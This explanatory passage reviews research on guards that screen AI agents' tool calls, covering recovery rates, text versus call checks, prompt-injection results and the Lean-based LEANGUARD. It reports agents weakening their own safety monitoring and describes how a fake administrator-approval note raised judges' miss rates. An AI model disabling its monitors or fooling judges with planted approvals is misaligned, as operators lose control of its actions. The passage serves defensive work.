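Naik and colleagues built a guard that did little damage of this kind. It checks whether a call's arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call is relevant. The agent gets two retries before the system alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard rescued 30 of 151 failed tasks (19.9%) and spoiled 2 of 429 successful ones (0.5%). By the break-even rule, a guard with these recovery and harm rates helps any agent with an accuracy below about 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the test scenarios, ran the guard and judged the results, so the true rates may be less favourable.

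The other 121 failures remained. The most common failure for Opus 4.5 was leaving out a necessary call, and a guard that inspects only proposed calls has nothing to inspect in that case.

### Does checking the call beat checking the text?

Verma and colleagues compared three safeguards by giving four models 400 scenarios involving tools such as payment systems, email and databases. The first safeguard judged the agent's text and blocked the tool if the text failed. The second judged the proposed tool call before it ran. The third also judged the call, and returned feedback so that the agent could revise its plan.

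| Safeguard | Runs with an unsafe call | *p*-value against no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | – |
| Check on text | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check before action | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check before action, with replanning | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The three safeguards ranked in the expected order, but the experiment doesn't establish that any of them is better than the others. The difference between checking text and checking calls could easily be chance (*p* = 0.744), as could the benefit of replanning (*p* = 0.614). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the check on text did best, leaving 2.4% of runs unsafe compared with 6.8% for the check before action. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to make a call when it refuses in words.

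Even the best safeguard left two-thirds of the unsafe calls in place, so checking at the right moment doesn't make up for a weak judge. In 31 attempts at replanning, no agent switched to a different unsafe call. That is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true rate of switching could still be nearly 10%.

The paper is inconsistent about its other results. The text gives task completion as 70% to 71% under all four conditions, but one figure's caption gives 34% to 38%. Completion changes little between conditions in either version, but the actual rate is uncertain. The paper also reports 1,600 scored runs per condition, while its unsafe rates match 1,000. With 1,000 runs, the check on text and the check with replanning differ by only ten runs.

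### Why test results may not carry over

Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so an operator can't predict a guard's effect from records of the agent running without it. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically until a guard blocks their first action. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation.

Reruns with a small agent suggest that a guard can cause some attacks to succeed while preventing others. On 389 matched tasks, one guard prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the guard on. For a more permissive guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these new successes. In a larger test, the stricter guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

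A guard that does well on hand-written examples may do much worse on injected instructions. On 60 hand-written tool calls, the best of four models that Ray tested as judges had a ranking score of 0.998. On instructions from AgentDojo, none of 23 judges scored above 0.858. Part of the drop is probably because the judges saw those instructions without the surrounding conversation. "Send the money to this account" is legitimate if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page, so a judge needs to know the source.

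Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which made the second call unauthorised. A model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier almost every time, scoring 0.967. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.561, barely better than guessing, and a half-billion-parameter model scored exactly 0.5. An operator therefore needs to give the guard the source of each instruction and check that the guard uses it.

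Setting a threshold also takes enough examples of real violations. Ray's method for keeping misses below 5% needs at least 19 such examples and blocks everything if it has fewer. The AgentDojo data, split in half for tuning and testing, had too few. With a looser target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

### What a proof covers

Ordinary code can replace the fallible judge where the operator can state the rules exactly. LEANGUARD's rules are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Some rules permit a type of call, some add requirements, and some prohibit calls outright. The decision is

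$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit holds} \;\wedge\; \text{all requirements hold} \;\wedge\; \text{no prohibition applies} \;\wedge\; \text{no error occurs}$$

The last condition means that the program denies a call if data is missing or malformed. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up an order. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the program allows satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. They proved this once for the program, so individual calls don't need new proofs.

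In the customer-service tests, agents made at least 33 forbidden record-changing calls without the guard and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when it only denied calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Only the loss with bare denials is statistically clear. With feedback, agents later completed 48 denied actions properly, up from 34 with bare denials.

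The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. A language model helped draft them from the written policies and people corrected them, but the proof can't reveal a requirement missed in both steps. The proof also doesn't cover the software that supplies the facts, so LEANGUARD can correctly apply a rule to a wrong fee reported by the bank's system. In the tests, a language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm a change, and it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

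Strict permissions can also make protection look better than it is. In a separate test of prompt injection, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents had permission only to read data. Their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing data. In telecoms, where few tasks required this, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Attacks that did their harm through the reply itself often still worked.

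### Who controls the layer

Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the guard. An agent that can edit the rules, switch off the check or reach a tool another way can defeat even a perfect guard. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

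The layer's rules, thresholds, logs and off switch must therefore be outside the agent's permissions, and the tools should accept calls only from the layer. Instructions in the agent's context, like those that Dai and Wang used, can't provide this separation because the agent can ignore them.

The agent shouldn't supply the evidence for its own approval either. When Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. LEANGUARD requires the customer to confirm on a separate screen, accepts each confirmation only once, and disregards claims of approval in messages or documents.

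General-purpose tools are the hardest to contain, since an agent that can run any command on a computer may be able to change the guard's files. LEANGUARD blocks such tools because it can't determine in advance what a command will do. An operator whose agent needs these tools has to run the agent on a machine that holds neither the guard nor the passwords for the systems the guard protects.
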